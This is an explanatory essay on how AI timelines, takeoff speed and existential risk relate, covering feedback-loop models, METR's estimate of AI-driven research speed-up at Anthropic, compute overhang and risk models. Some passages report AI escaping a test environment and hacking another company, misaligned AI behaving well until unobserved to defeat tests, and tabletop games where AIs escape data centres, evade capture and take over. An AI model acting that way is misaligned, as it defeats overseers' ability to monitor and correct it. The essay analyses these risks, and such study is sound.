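The order in which AI learns to do different jobs matters too. In Davidson's framework takeoff starts when AI could automate 20% of tasks across the whole economy, and AI research might be among the first jobs to go or among the last. It calls for deep understanding and creativity, which suggests that it will be late. But the reviewer listed several reasons why it could be early:

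- Much of the work is coding, and a computer can often check automatically whether code is correct.
- Benchmarks make progress in AI fairly easy to measure, which helps developers to train AI for the work.
- The work is almost purely cognitive, so a shortage of robots or the need to reorganise a workplace would cause fewer delays.
- AI companies are better placed than almost anyone to automate their own work, and have more reason to.

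If AI research is automated early, AGI comes sooner. The takeoff is longer if measured from when AI begins to help with research, because that happens earlier, but shorter if measured from the 20% mark for the whole economy, because AI is already speeding up progress by then.

### When the feedback loop accelerates

In the worked example, AI's help speeds up research by a fixed factor of two. In practice, better AI does more of the research, which in turn produces better AI. This loop can speed up or fade, depending on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

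Davidson illustrated the condition in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. His example was a single AGI that writes one research paper a month. After three months and three papers, it has made its own software twice as efficient, so the same chips can now run two AGIs, which write two papers a month. The next doubling takes more papers because the easy ideas have gone. If it takes four, the two AGIs need only two months and progress has accelerated. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress has slowed. Davidson called the first case "Foom" and the second "Fizzle".

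If each doubling of efficiency takes *k* times as much research as the one before, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *k* / 2

Each doubling takes less time than the last when *k* is less than 2, and more time when *k* is more than 2. For doublings to speed up, each gain in research ability has to produce a more than proportional further gain. If the first doubling takes three papers and the second takes four, *k* is about 1.3. If *k* stays there, successive doublings take 3, 2, 1.3 and 0.9 months, and an endless series of them would fit into nine months, so some other limit would have to end the acceleration before then. If the second doubling takes eight papers instead, *k* is about 2.7, and the doublings take 3, 4 and 5.3 months.

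Davidson's evidence in 2023 put *k* close to the borderline. Epoch AI had studied how much research it took to improve the efficiency of algorithms for ImageNet, a set of pictures used to test image recognition. The second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice as much effort as the first, which is just low enough for acceleration. Davidson warned that the data were very noisy and that algorithms for AGI might behave differently.

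Large experiments can take weeks or months, and adding AI researchers doesn't make the chips run them faster. Davidson considered this the strongest objection to a rapid acceleration, though not a decisive one. Some economists he had spoken to expected such bottlenecks to limit progress severely. In the most extreme version of their view, no amount of extra intellectual work could make progress more than two or three times faster. But Davidson noted that developers can find better prompts, fine-tuning and ways of connecting a model to tools without large experiments. A single improvement of this sort often helps performance in a particular area more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and sometimes more than a twentyfold one.

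Retraining also causes delay, since some improvements take effect only when a company trains a new model from scratch. Davidson answered that a company with improvements worth a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute could train for one month instead of three and still keep a gain of more than 3,000-fold. The reviewer of his report noted that progress can keep accelerating without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. If a company always takes at least a month to put a better AI to work, the doublings can't keep getting shorter at the rate in Davidson's example.

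A fading loop could still produce a burst of fast progress. Davidson thought that software might improve ten times faster for a while once AGI exists. Algorithms had been gaining about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year in training efficiency, so at ten times that rate they would gain four orders of magnitude in a year. He compared this to going from GPT-2 to something close to GPT-4. Before AGI the loop is weaker because people still do part of the research, and their number doesn't double when the software gets better.

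### Belief in the loop as a second common cause

The strength of the feedback loop affects both timelines and takeoff. The next table again assumes that AGI is six orders of magnitude away and that AI starts to help halfway there. The loop changes the pace over the last three orders of magnitude, and the table gives that pace in orders of magnitude per year.

| Feedback loop | Pace over the last three orders of magnitude | AGI after | Takeoff |
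|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 2, then 1.5, then 1.2 | 5 years | 2 years |
| Steady | 2 throughout | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Accelerating | 2, then 4, then 8 | 3.9 years | 0.9 years |

AI starts to help after three years in every row, so any time the loop cuts from the takeoff is also cut from the time until AGI. Among forecasters who disagreed only about the strength of the loop, short timelines would correlate positively with fast takeoff.

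The effect could be large. In Davidson's simulation, AI's contribution to research and economic growth shortened the takeoff from twelve years to five. If the takeoff starts on the same date in both cases, AGI comes seven years sooner.

Research acceleration can therefore link short timelines to either slow or fast takeoff, depending on what people disagree about. If they disagree about when AI starts to help, short timelines go with slow takeoff, as Christiano's argument implies. Disagreement about how much it helps, and whether its help keeps growing, links short timelines to fast takeoff instead, which reinforces the link that comes from difficulty.

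### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The size of Christiano's effect depends on how much AI speeds up research before AGI. Outsiders had to rely mostly on what AI companies chose to publish until 5 November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave the first detailed outside estimate of this speedup at a leading AI company.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers, code and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

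The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends heavily on which models METR counts and how it analyses them. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the assessment. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7, and the newsletter thezvi attributes the increase to 1.9 to newer internal models. According to the newsletter, one could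 still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI), explains why METR settled on AI as the main cause. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of these explains why it has lasted.

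These estimates give a rough value for *s*. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. In the worked example, each extra order of magnitude of help would then bring AGI about five months closer. The figure would be about two months with METR's lower estimate of 1.3 for the overall speed-up, and about six months with its upper estimate of 3. An effect of that size would matter to a forecast, but it is smaller than the one-year delay from an extra order of magnitude of difficulty.

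METR's finding supports Christiano's side of his dispute with Yudkowsky in one respect. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. If METR is right, AI can make a big difference to research well before it can do the research alone. The finding doesn't rule out the kind of later jump Yudkowsky expects.

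It also leaves open whether the loop is accelerating. A doubling of the pace fits even the extreme view, which Davidson heard from economists, that progress can never go more than two or three times faster. Showing that the loop satisfies his condition would require evidence that the pace keeps rising as the models improve. METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns, or of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it wasn't confident in this part of its findings.

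Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

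METR listed reasons why the true speed-up could be smaller than its estimate. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in AI's wider abilities. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison.

### Evidence from other measures

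In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and an index of mathematical ability. Epoch fitted several curves to past results on each measure, including a straight line and a curve that steepens without limit, and tested how well each curve predicted results that hadn't been used to fit it. Epoch traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if people do all the research, so the acceleration doesn't by itself show a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI.

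Measures of individual productivity track the feedback loop more directly, but they are much higher than METR's estimate for the company as a whole. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had given their answers little thought. Even if the answers were accurate, a company whose staff work 12 times faster might progress only twice as fast, since experiments still take time and need chips.

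Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already questioned an earlier claim of this kind. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its current situation and one where its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, writing and thinking as well as coding. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

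Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead tried to use the amount of code written to estimate the gain in researchers' output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output didn't necessarily grow eightfold. Kwa still found that, under several standard economic models, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. Even if each researcher's output doubled, AI progress wouldn't necessarily be twice as fast, for the same reason as with the polls.

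Evidence from OpenAI points to less acceleration. In mid-November 2026, the company reported a much smaller effect than METR had estimated at Anthropic. Two months before METR published its assessment, the writer Ramez Naam objected in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat. Benchmarks mostly consist of well-specified tasks, so if AI improves quickly on those but not on open-ended research, a benchmark index will overstate how much AI contributes to its own development. In the worked example, *s* would then be closer to 1, and Christiano's effect and the feedback loop would both change the date of AGI by less.

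## How the stock of computing power can make a later AGI arrive faster

The world's stock of AI chips grows every year, whether or not AGI gets closer. If AGI depends on a better algorithm, developers will have more chips to run it on if the breakthrough comes later, so takeoff could be faster. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses that term for a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. There would then probably be many such systems as soon as there was one. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, powerful AI is likely to remain rare for a while.

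The argument has three steps:

1. Chip makers keep adding to the stock because existing uses of AI pay for it.
2. Researchers find the missing algorithm on a date that doesn't depend on the size of the stock.
3. Developers switch existing chips to the new algorithm much faster than anyone could build new ones.

Suppose today's stock of chips would be just enough for AGI with the right algorithm, and superintelligence takes 1,000 times as much computation. The stock grows 2.5-fold a year, or about tenfold every two and a half years. For simplicity, assume that AI doesn't help with research and that algorithms stop improving after the breakthrough.

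| Breakthrough and AGI after | Stock by then, compared with today | Further growth needed for superintelligence | Takeoff from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | the same | 1,000-fold | 7.5 years |
| 2.5 years | 10 times | 100-fold | 5 years |
| 5 years | 100 times | 10-fold | 2.5 years |
| 7.5 years | 1,000 times | none | only the time it takes to train the model |

Superintelligence arrives after about 7.5 years in every row, because the supply of chips determines its date. Each year of delay before AGI shortens the takeoff by a year. If forecasters disagreed only about when the breakthrough will come, those who expected it sooner would also expect a slower takeoff. But a breakthrough after 20 years would not lead to a faster takeoff than one after 7.5 years.

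The number of AGIs that the stock of computing power could run may grow faster than the stock itself. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### Altman's case for short timelines

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the overhang as an argument for reaching AGI soon. He wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. Shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier, and to make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

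A forum post from 2023, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, fills in the reasoning. Its two writers had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and didn't fully accept the conclusion. They also granted that long timelines followed by an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, but the argument is that this combination is harder to get. It needs four premises:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
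2. Such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Only a few companies, all Western, are at the frontier, and most of them acknowledge the risks, so they could agree to go slowly. The overhang may also be smaller now than it will be later, after a jump in chip technology or investment, or after a moratorium on large training runs during which chips keep improving.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, governments can respond to AI that already exists, and people can learn to live with it.
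4. Humanity can get through such a takeoff safely, for instance because developers slow down when tests reveal danger, or because each generation of AI helps to align the next.

The third premise depends on how many months before takeoff are exchanged for each month during it. One commenter guessed that better algorithms and better chips contribute about equally to progress. If so, a six-month pause in AI development shortens takeoff by about three months, because chips keep improving during the pause. Forgoing the pause is then worthwhile only if a month of takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand. Another commenter thought that for alignment research it was worth ten times as much. The first commenter's guess also implies that a six-month pause still adds three months overall. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* accordingly separates the claim that an overhang makes pausing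 harmful from the weaker claim that it makes pausing less helpful than it seems.

The second premise links timelines to takeoff speed, and whether it holds depends on what "overhang" means. *Taboo "compute overhang"* criticizes researchers' use of the term in several senses, and suggests defining overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. By this definition, short timelines could come with a large overhang, because AGI might arrive before developers had bought all the chips they could.

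A commenter on that post proposed that Altman instead meant a "post-AGI" overhang, the extra intelligence that better algorithms could get out of the same computation that built the first AGI. The commenter thought an early AGI would clearly leave less of this overhang. An early AGI would probably run on a smaller computer, which supports the commenter's view, but its algorithms would also be less refined and leave more to improve.

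### Spending more to shorten timelines

Companies can make AGI arrive sooner by buying more chips, but those chips then add to the stock available during takeoff. Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that Altman's plans to expand chip production conflict with his argument. In early 2024, Altman was trying to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure.

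If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls Altman's argument an excuse. Its page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* adds two objections that apply even if no chips are idle when AGI arrives. First, an AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand smarter AIs run. Second, if training takes far more computation than running the finished AI, the end of training frees enough hardware to run many copies.

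*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* quantifies the effect of spending. Like Davidson's framework, it combines spending, chips and algorithms, each measured in orders of magnitude. Takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed level, roughly where AI can automate 90% of cognitive work. Each of the three can improve only by a limited amount. If spending contributes one more order of magnitude before takeoff, chips and algorithms together need to contribute one fewer, which leaves them more room to improve once takeoff starts. AI researchers can then make the remaining improvements in algorithms very quickly, because better software needs no new factories.

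Higher spending also lets more copies of an AI researcher run on the computer that trained it. In the model, 100 times the spending allows ten times as many copies, and 100 times as many copies do ten times as much research. A 10,000-fold increase in spending therefore allows 100 times as many copies, which makes research on algorithms ten times faster.

The model's author tripled the rate at which developers use up the room for more spending before takeoff. The peak speed of takeoff rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year without the effect of extra AI researchers, and from 24 to 52 with it. The author chose several settings arbitrarily and considered the comparison more meaningful than the figures. Raising investment in Davidson's simulation gave a trend in the same direction.

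Early spending made no difference to peak speed if timelines were long enough for spending to reach its maximum before takeoff anyway. Pausing work on algorithms had much the same effect as spending more, because it also left more improvements for AI to find.

One commenter thought the model underestimates the benefits of spending quickly. The model treats the room for more spending as fixed, but this room doubles every couple of years as the world produces more AI chips. Using it up early gives it less time to grow, which is close to Altman's original argument.

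On this model, if AGI comes early because it needs less computation than people thought, developers will have trained it on a smaller computer that can run fewer copies, so takeoff may be gentler. This is a reason to be more hopeful on learning that timelines are short, but not a reason to shorten them by spending more. Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI in 2029, one because developers will soon find an algorithm that needs little computation and the other because companies are buying so many chips. The second should expect the faster takeoff.

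### Evidence from earlier pauses

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress and rapid catch-up followed. The closest case was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. It then rose rapidly for two years because cars could use jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime, but it still didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

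Heninger gave several possible reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled people move to other fields, and a ban on AI development would reduce demand for chips. A reader replied on AI Impacts' blog that progress in many technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computation, which gets cheaper even during a pause. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a company that pauses would probably end up somewhere between catching up completely and staying behind because it resumes at its old rate.

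This evidence is less relevant to an AGI that comes late because nobody has found the right algorithm. Companies would keep selling the AI they already had and using the revenue to buy chips. Heninger excluded pauses with technical causes, but one he came across fits the pattern of late and fast progress. Optical cables stopped improving until engineers could make three changes at once, and then improved unusually fast until they caught up with the old trend.

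### Growth at the time AGI arrives

If developers already have the right algorithms and are waiting for enough computation, there are no spare chips when AGI arrives. In that case, takeoff is faster if AGI arrives before the growth of computing power slows, as in the argument from difficulty.

The leading AI companies' computing power is still growing faster than the world's stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the chips in operation. If they started from 20% and both growth rates continued, their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five.

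Keeping up fourfold growth after that would mean more than doubling the world's investment in AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

The supply of new chips is already growing more slowly than it did at the start of the boom. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that additions to computing capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also saw signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant.

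Construction times are another limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports a common expectation that by 2030 AI will use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing, so producers will have little capacity left to convert to AI chips.

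Suppose superintelligence takes 100 times as much computation as the first AGI, and better algorithms don't reduce this. If developers' computing power is growing fourfold a year when AGI arrives, and keeps growing at that rate, they reach superintelligence in 3.3 years. It takes them five years if the growth is 2.5-fold and more than eleven if it is 1.5-fold. If growth slows over time, short timelines would then go with fast takeoff.

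Few chips seem to be idle in 2026. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that leading AI companies worried they had bought too little computing power, and Second Thoughts notes that rents for four-year-old chips have soared. But a busy chip can still be part of an overhang if its owner can switch it to a new AI. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so in principle it could have expanded seven- to tenfold by renting everyone else's chips. If two companies together already had 80%, they could expand by only a quarter. By this measure the overhang is larger now than it will be later, whereas Altman's argument requires it to be smaller now.

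### The effect on the correlation

The stock of chips therefore links short timelines to slow takeoff mainly among people who think AGI needs a new idea but disagree about when someone will have it. Among people who think AGI mainly needs more computation, the expected slowdown in the growth of computing power links short timelines to fast takeoff, which strengthens the link that comes from how difficult AGI is to build.

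The slowdown also means that each year of delay adds less to the overhang. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a year's delay adds 0.4 orders of magnitude. If spending on chips stopped rising, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which chip performance per dollar improves, which Epoch AI estimates at about 30% a year. A year's delay would then add only about 0.1 orders of magnitude. In that case, someone who expects the missing idea in 2035 has good reason to predict a faster takeoff than someone who expects it in 2028, but the same seven-year difference between 2045 and 2052 should change the prediction much less.

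## How less time could mean more risk

Kokotajlo's third claim in 2022 was that short timelines and fast takeoff both raise p(doom) because they leave the world less time. Short timelines leave fewer years before AGI to do research, build institutions and pass laws, while a fast takeoff leaves fewer months to notice and correct failures once AI is already powerful.

Suppose one forecaster in 2026 expects AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2033, which leaves two years for preparation and five for correction. Another expects AGI in 2040 and superintelligence six months later, which leaves 14 years for preparation and half a year for correction. Which forecaster has more reason to worry depends on how much each kind of time reduces the risk.

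### The years before AGI

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a future in which AI doesn't fully take over AI research until the end of 2045. People who work on AI safety would have had 20 more years to understand the problem and gather resources, and society would already be used to AI. Forethought also expects a slower takeoff than if AI took over research sooner, so the world would have more time both before and during takeoff. But China would be about as likely as the United States to be in the lead. The safety community might also struggle to spend its money well if the field had become crowded or the important work had moved to China.

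Some preparations take years. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China agree to slow AI down and that each check the other is complying. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the equipment for monitoring each other's data centres would take one to two years to prepare. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, worries that an AI company could make a breakthrough while the two governments are still negotiating. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first.

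Research done long before AGI may be worth less than research done shortly before it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that many alignment experiments need an AI model. If researchers choose a type of model that developers later abandon, much of the work may not apply to its replacement. As superintelligence gets closer, researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. A new technique can also make earlier work less useful. Kokotajlo gives the example of AI that keeps learning on the job, which might break many of the alignment methods developers use now.

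### The months of takeoff

In July 2026, an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to escape from a test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded later that month, the interviewer asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't keep learning from such incidents. He answered that some failures stay hidden. A misaligned AI that understands its situation may behave well until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on tests to find the problem.

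He also expects delays to add up. Developers may go through several new approaches to building AI on the way to superintelligence, with several training runs for each, and they may have to stop and start again more than once. Safe systems may also need more computation to run. If a safe design needs ten times as much as an unsafe one, a company whose computing power is growing quickly can run it after waiting a year or two, but in a race it can't wait that long.

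McAleese argues more generally that haste favours unsafe AI, because building an aligned superintelligence means solving two problems, how to build it and how to align it, while building a misaligned one means solving only the first. The winner of a race is therefore more likely to have skipped alignment. He compares this to nuclear fusion, which engineers used in a bomb in the 1950s but still can't use to generate electricity.

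Kokotajlo thinks three months is far too little time to solve alignment and that it will probably take more than a year. If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, as capable as humans and thinking 100 times as fast, could do it in a few years.

According to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (Wilbin, 2026), every AI company plans to use AI to make AI safe. This weakens the argument that a fast takeoff leaves too little time for safety research. If AI makes both safety research and the rest of AI research ten times faster, developers still get the same amount of safety research done between one level of capability and the next, but in three months instead of 30.

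A fast takeoff would still leave less time for work that AI can't speed up. Researchers need time to check the AI's work, and governments need time to decide what to do. Kokotajlo expects social change to lag behind AI because people will still think at their usual speed, although AI advisers should help somewhat. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists governments' lack of time to make policy among the problems that Plan A is meant to reduce. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that the plan would spread AI development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

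The companies' plan also requires AI to become good enough at safety research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Critics doubt this will happen, because they think an AI that could solve the hard parts of alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. Plan A tries to avoid this problem by pausing AI development when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Developers would then use these AIs for alignment research, keeping them in secure data centres and monitoring them with other AIs. A slow takeoff gives developers more time at this level, but in a fast one AIs may pass it within weeks.

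### Warning shots

A warning shot is an AI failure serious enough to alarm people but not so serious that they can't recover. A slow takeoff should produce more warning shots, because there is a longer period in which AI can do visible damage but can't take over. People also have longer to act on each one.

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. In many games, leaders let things get very dangerous and then reversed course, usually too late, after an incident such as an AI escaping from its data centre. In about four games, countries shut down most of the world's data centres because an AI had escaped, but the AI was still moving between laptops to avoid capture when the game ended. In another game, AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align the next generation, and the players acting as chief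 executives told them to go faster.

These games are weak evidence about what real leaders would do. They are also weak evidence about slow takeoffs, because most of them start a few months before AI automates AI research and cover only about a year. But they show how a warning can fail in a fast takeoff, even if everyone understands it.

The Hugging Face hack in 2026 was a warning that came before AI had fully automated AI research. Such a warning is more useful if AGI is still many years away than if it is two years away, because governments and companies have more time to respond with laws and better safeguards. The value of a warning shot therefore depends on timelines as well as takeoff speed.

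### Cotra's argument about a developer's lead

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that takeoff speed underlies most of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Her measure of takeoff, in years of technological progress per calendar year, shows what a lead in AI would be worth:

technological lead = lead in calendar time × years of progress per calendar year

The rates in this table are invented.

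| Years of progress per calendar year | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months |
| 10 | 5 years |
| 100 | 50 years |
| 400 | 200 years |

Cotra thinks that if a six-month lead in AI means a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to build AGI can probably impose its will on every other. A misaligned AI could also drive humanity extinct if it could easily design a plague to kill everyone and build machines that let it survive without people. Both dangers seem remote to someone who expects AI only to speed up research modestly, with no takeoff.

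Her case for slowing down depends on takeoff speed in the same way. If progress is fast enough, a slowdown could give people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrives. If progress continues at its old pace, there is much less to gain by slowing it.

But Cotra's measure combines how fast AI progresses with how powerful it gets. People who expect no takeoff also expect that AI won't be able to invent a doomsday weapon soon, and this alone is enough to give them a low p(doom). Part of the correlation between fast takeoff and high p(doom) may therefore come from beliefs about AI's power rather than from a shortage of time.

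A lead can also reduce risk, because the leading company can use it to work on safety. If its rivals are six months behind, it can pause for up to six months before they catch up. A six-month pause would double the length of a six-month takeoff but add only a tenth to a five-year one. But in a fast takeoff, a company six months ahead may be tempted to keep going and use its advantage. Kokotajlo thinks a gap of that size could let one company or government dominate the rest if AI is rapidly improving itself, but would matter little otherwise.

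### McAleese's model

McAleese tried to estimate how much an extra year before superintelligence would change existential risk. He used Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, accumulate for as long as the world remains vulnerable to them. Step risks come from a single dangerous transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. McAleese assumed that an aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from all other existential risks.

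The model has three main inputs:

- **Risk from AI at the start.** McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. With no alignment research at all, he thought the risk might be 90% or more. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from AI this century at 10%, but he was assuming that people would make a serious effort to reduce it.
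- **The value of alignment research.** McAleese guessed that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so it would take about 50 years to solve the problem.
- **Other dangers.** Using Ord's estimates, McAleese put all state risks together at only about 0.003% a year. Step risks from other technologies, mainly engineered pandemics and dangers that nobody has foreseen yet, come to about 8% this century.

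The total risk is the chance that either AI or something else causes a catastrophe:

total risk = 1 − (1 − risk from AI) × (1 − risk from everything else)

The table applies this to four arrival dates, with the 8% spread evenly over the century.

| Superintelligence arrives in | Risk from AI | Risk from everything else before then | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 40% | 0.9% | 40.5% |
| 2052 | 20% | 2.7% | 22.2% |
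| 2072 | 0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2102 | 0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

If two forecasters both accept these numbers, but one expects superintelligence in 2032 and the other in 2052, their estimates of total risk should differ by about 18 percentage points, which is a strong link between timelines and p(doom). Delaying superintelligence past 2072 only increases total risk, because the risk from AI has already fallen to zero by then.

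The result depends almost entirely on how much a year of alignment research lowers the risk. If it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, the total is 49.5% for 2032 and 48.4% for 2052, so 20 extra years hardly matter. McAleese called his estimates very uncertain and aimed only to get within a factor of ten. That was enough for his comparison with state risks, since one percentage point is about 300 times 0.003%, but it is too imprecise to show how strongly timelines and p(doom) should correlate.

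He assumed steady progress because he saw reasons for it to slow down and to speed up. It may slow as researchers solve the easier problems first, but it may speed up if there are more researchers each year and their work becomes more relevant. If progress speeds up near the end, a few extra years just before superintelligence are worth much more than his average suggests.

The model also leaves out takeoff speed, since it treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single event. It includes the years people have to prepare before that event, but not the months they might have during takeoff to correct mistakes.

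### What waiting can cost

McAleese's strongest argument for building superintelligence sooner is that it could arrive before other dangerous technologies. If aligned, it could then help humanity manage them, leaving only one dangerous transition to face without such help instead of several. But building it sooner also leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel out the benefit. McAleese preferred to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

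If AGI arrives later, more organisations may also be competing to build it. McAleese argued that as computers get cheaper, more organisations will be able to afford to build superintelligence, including some that can't afford a safety team. In the extreme case, anyone with a personal computer could build it. More developers will find it harder to agree on precautions, and regulators will find small projects harder to detect.

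Even a deliberate slowdown can go on too long. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons:

- International agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026.
- Plan A's designers think each country could hide about 1.5% of its AI chips. They estimate that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.
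- Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, and inspectors couldn't find all of it.
- Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers become more likely to strike the longer the world waits for AI that could help prevent them.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the best delay is "decades and not centuries". By McAleese's reasoning, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year reduces the risk from AI by more than it increases all other risks combined. Under his estimates, this holds for 50 years. These drawbacks therefore limit how long a slowdown should last, but they aren't a reason to think that AGI in 2028 is safer than AGI in 2040.

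Extra time also helps little if researchers can't use it to work on alignment. In about two of the AI Futures Project's games, countries restricted computing power so tightly that researchers made little progress over several years. A new government then lifted the limits, AI advanced quickly to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over.

### Which combination is safest

Some people think that more time before takeoff reduces risk, while more time during takeoff increases it. In a forum debate about the four combinations of timelines and takeoff speed, one commenter tentatively chose long timelines with a fast takeoff as the safest. The commenter mainly worried that nobody had solved the technical problem of alignment and that competition would push companies to deploy unsafe models. Long timelines help with the technical problem. A slow takeoff lets developers learn by trial and error,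 but it also gives companies more time to compete over powerful AI.

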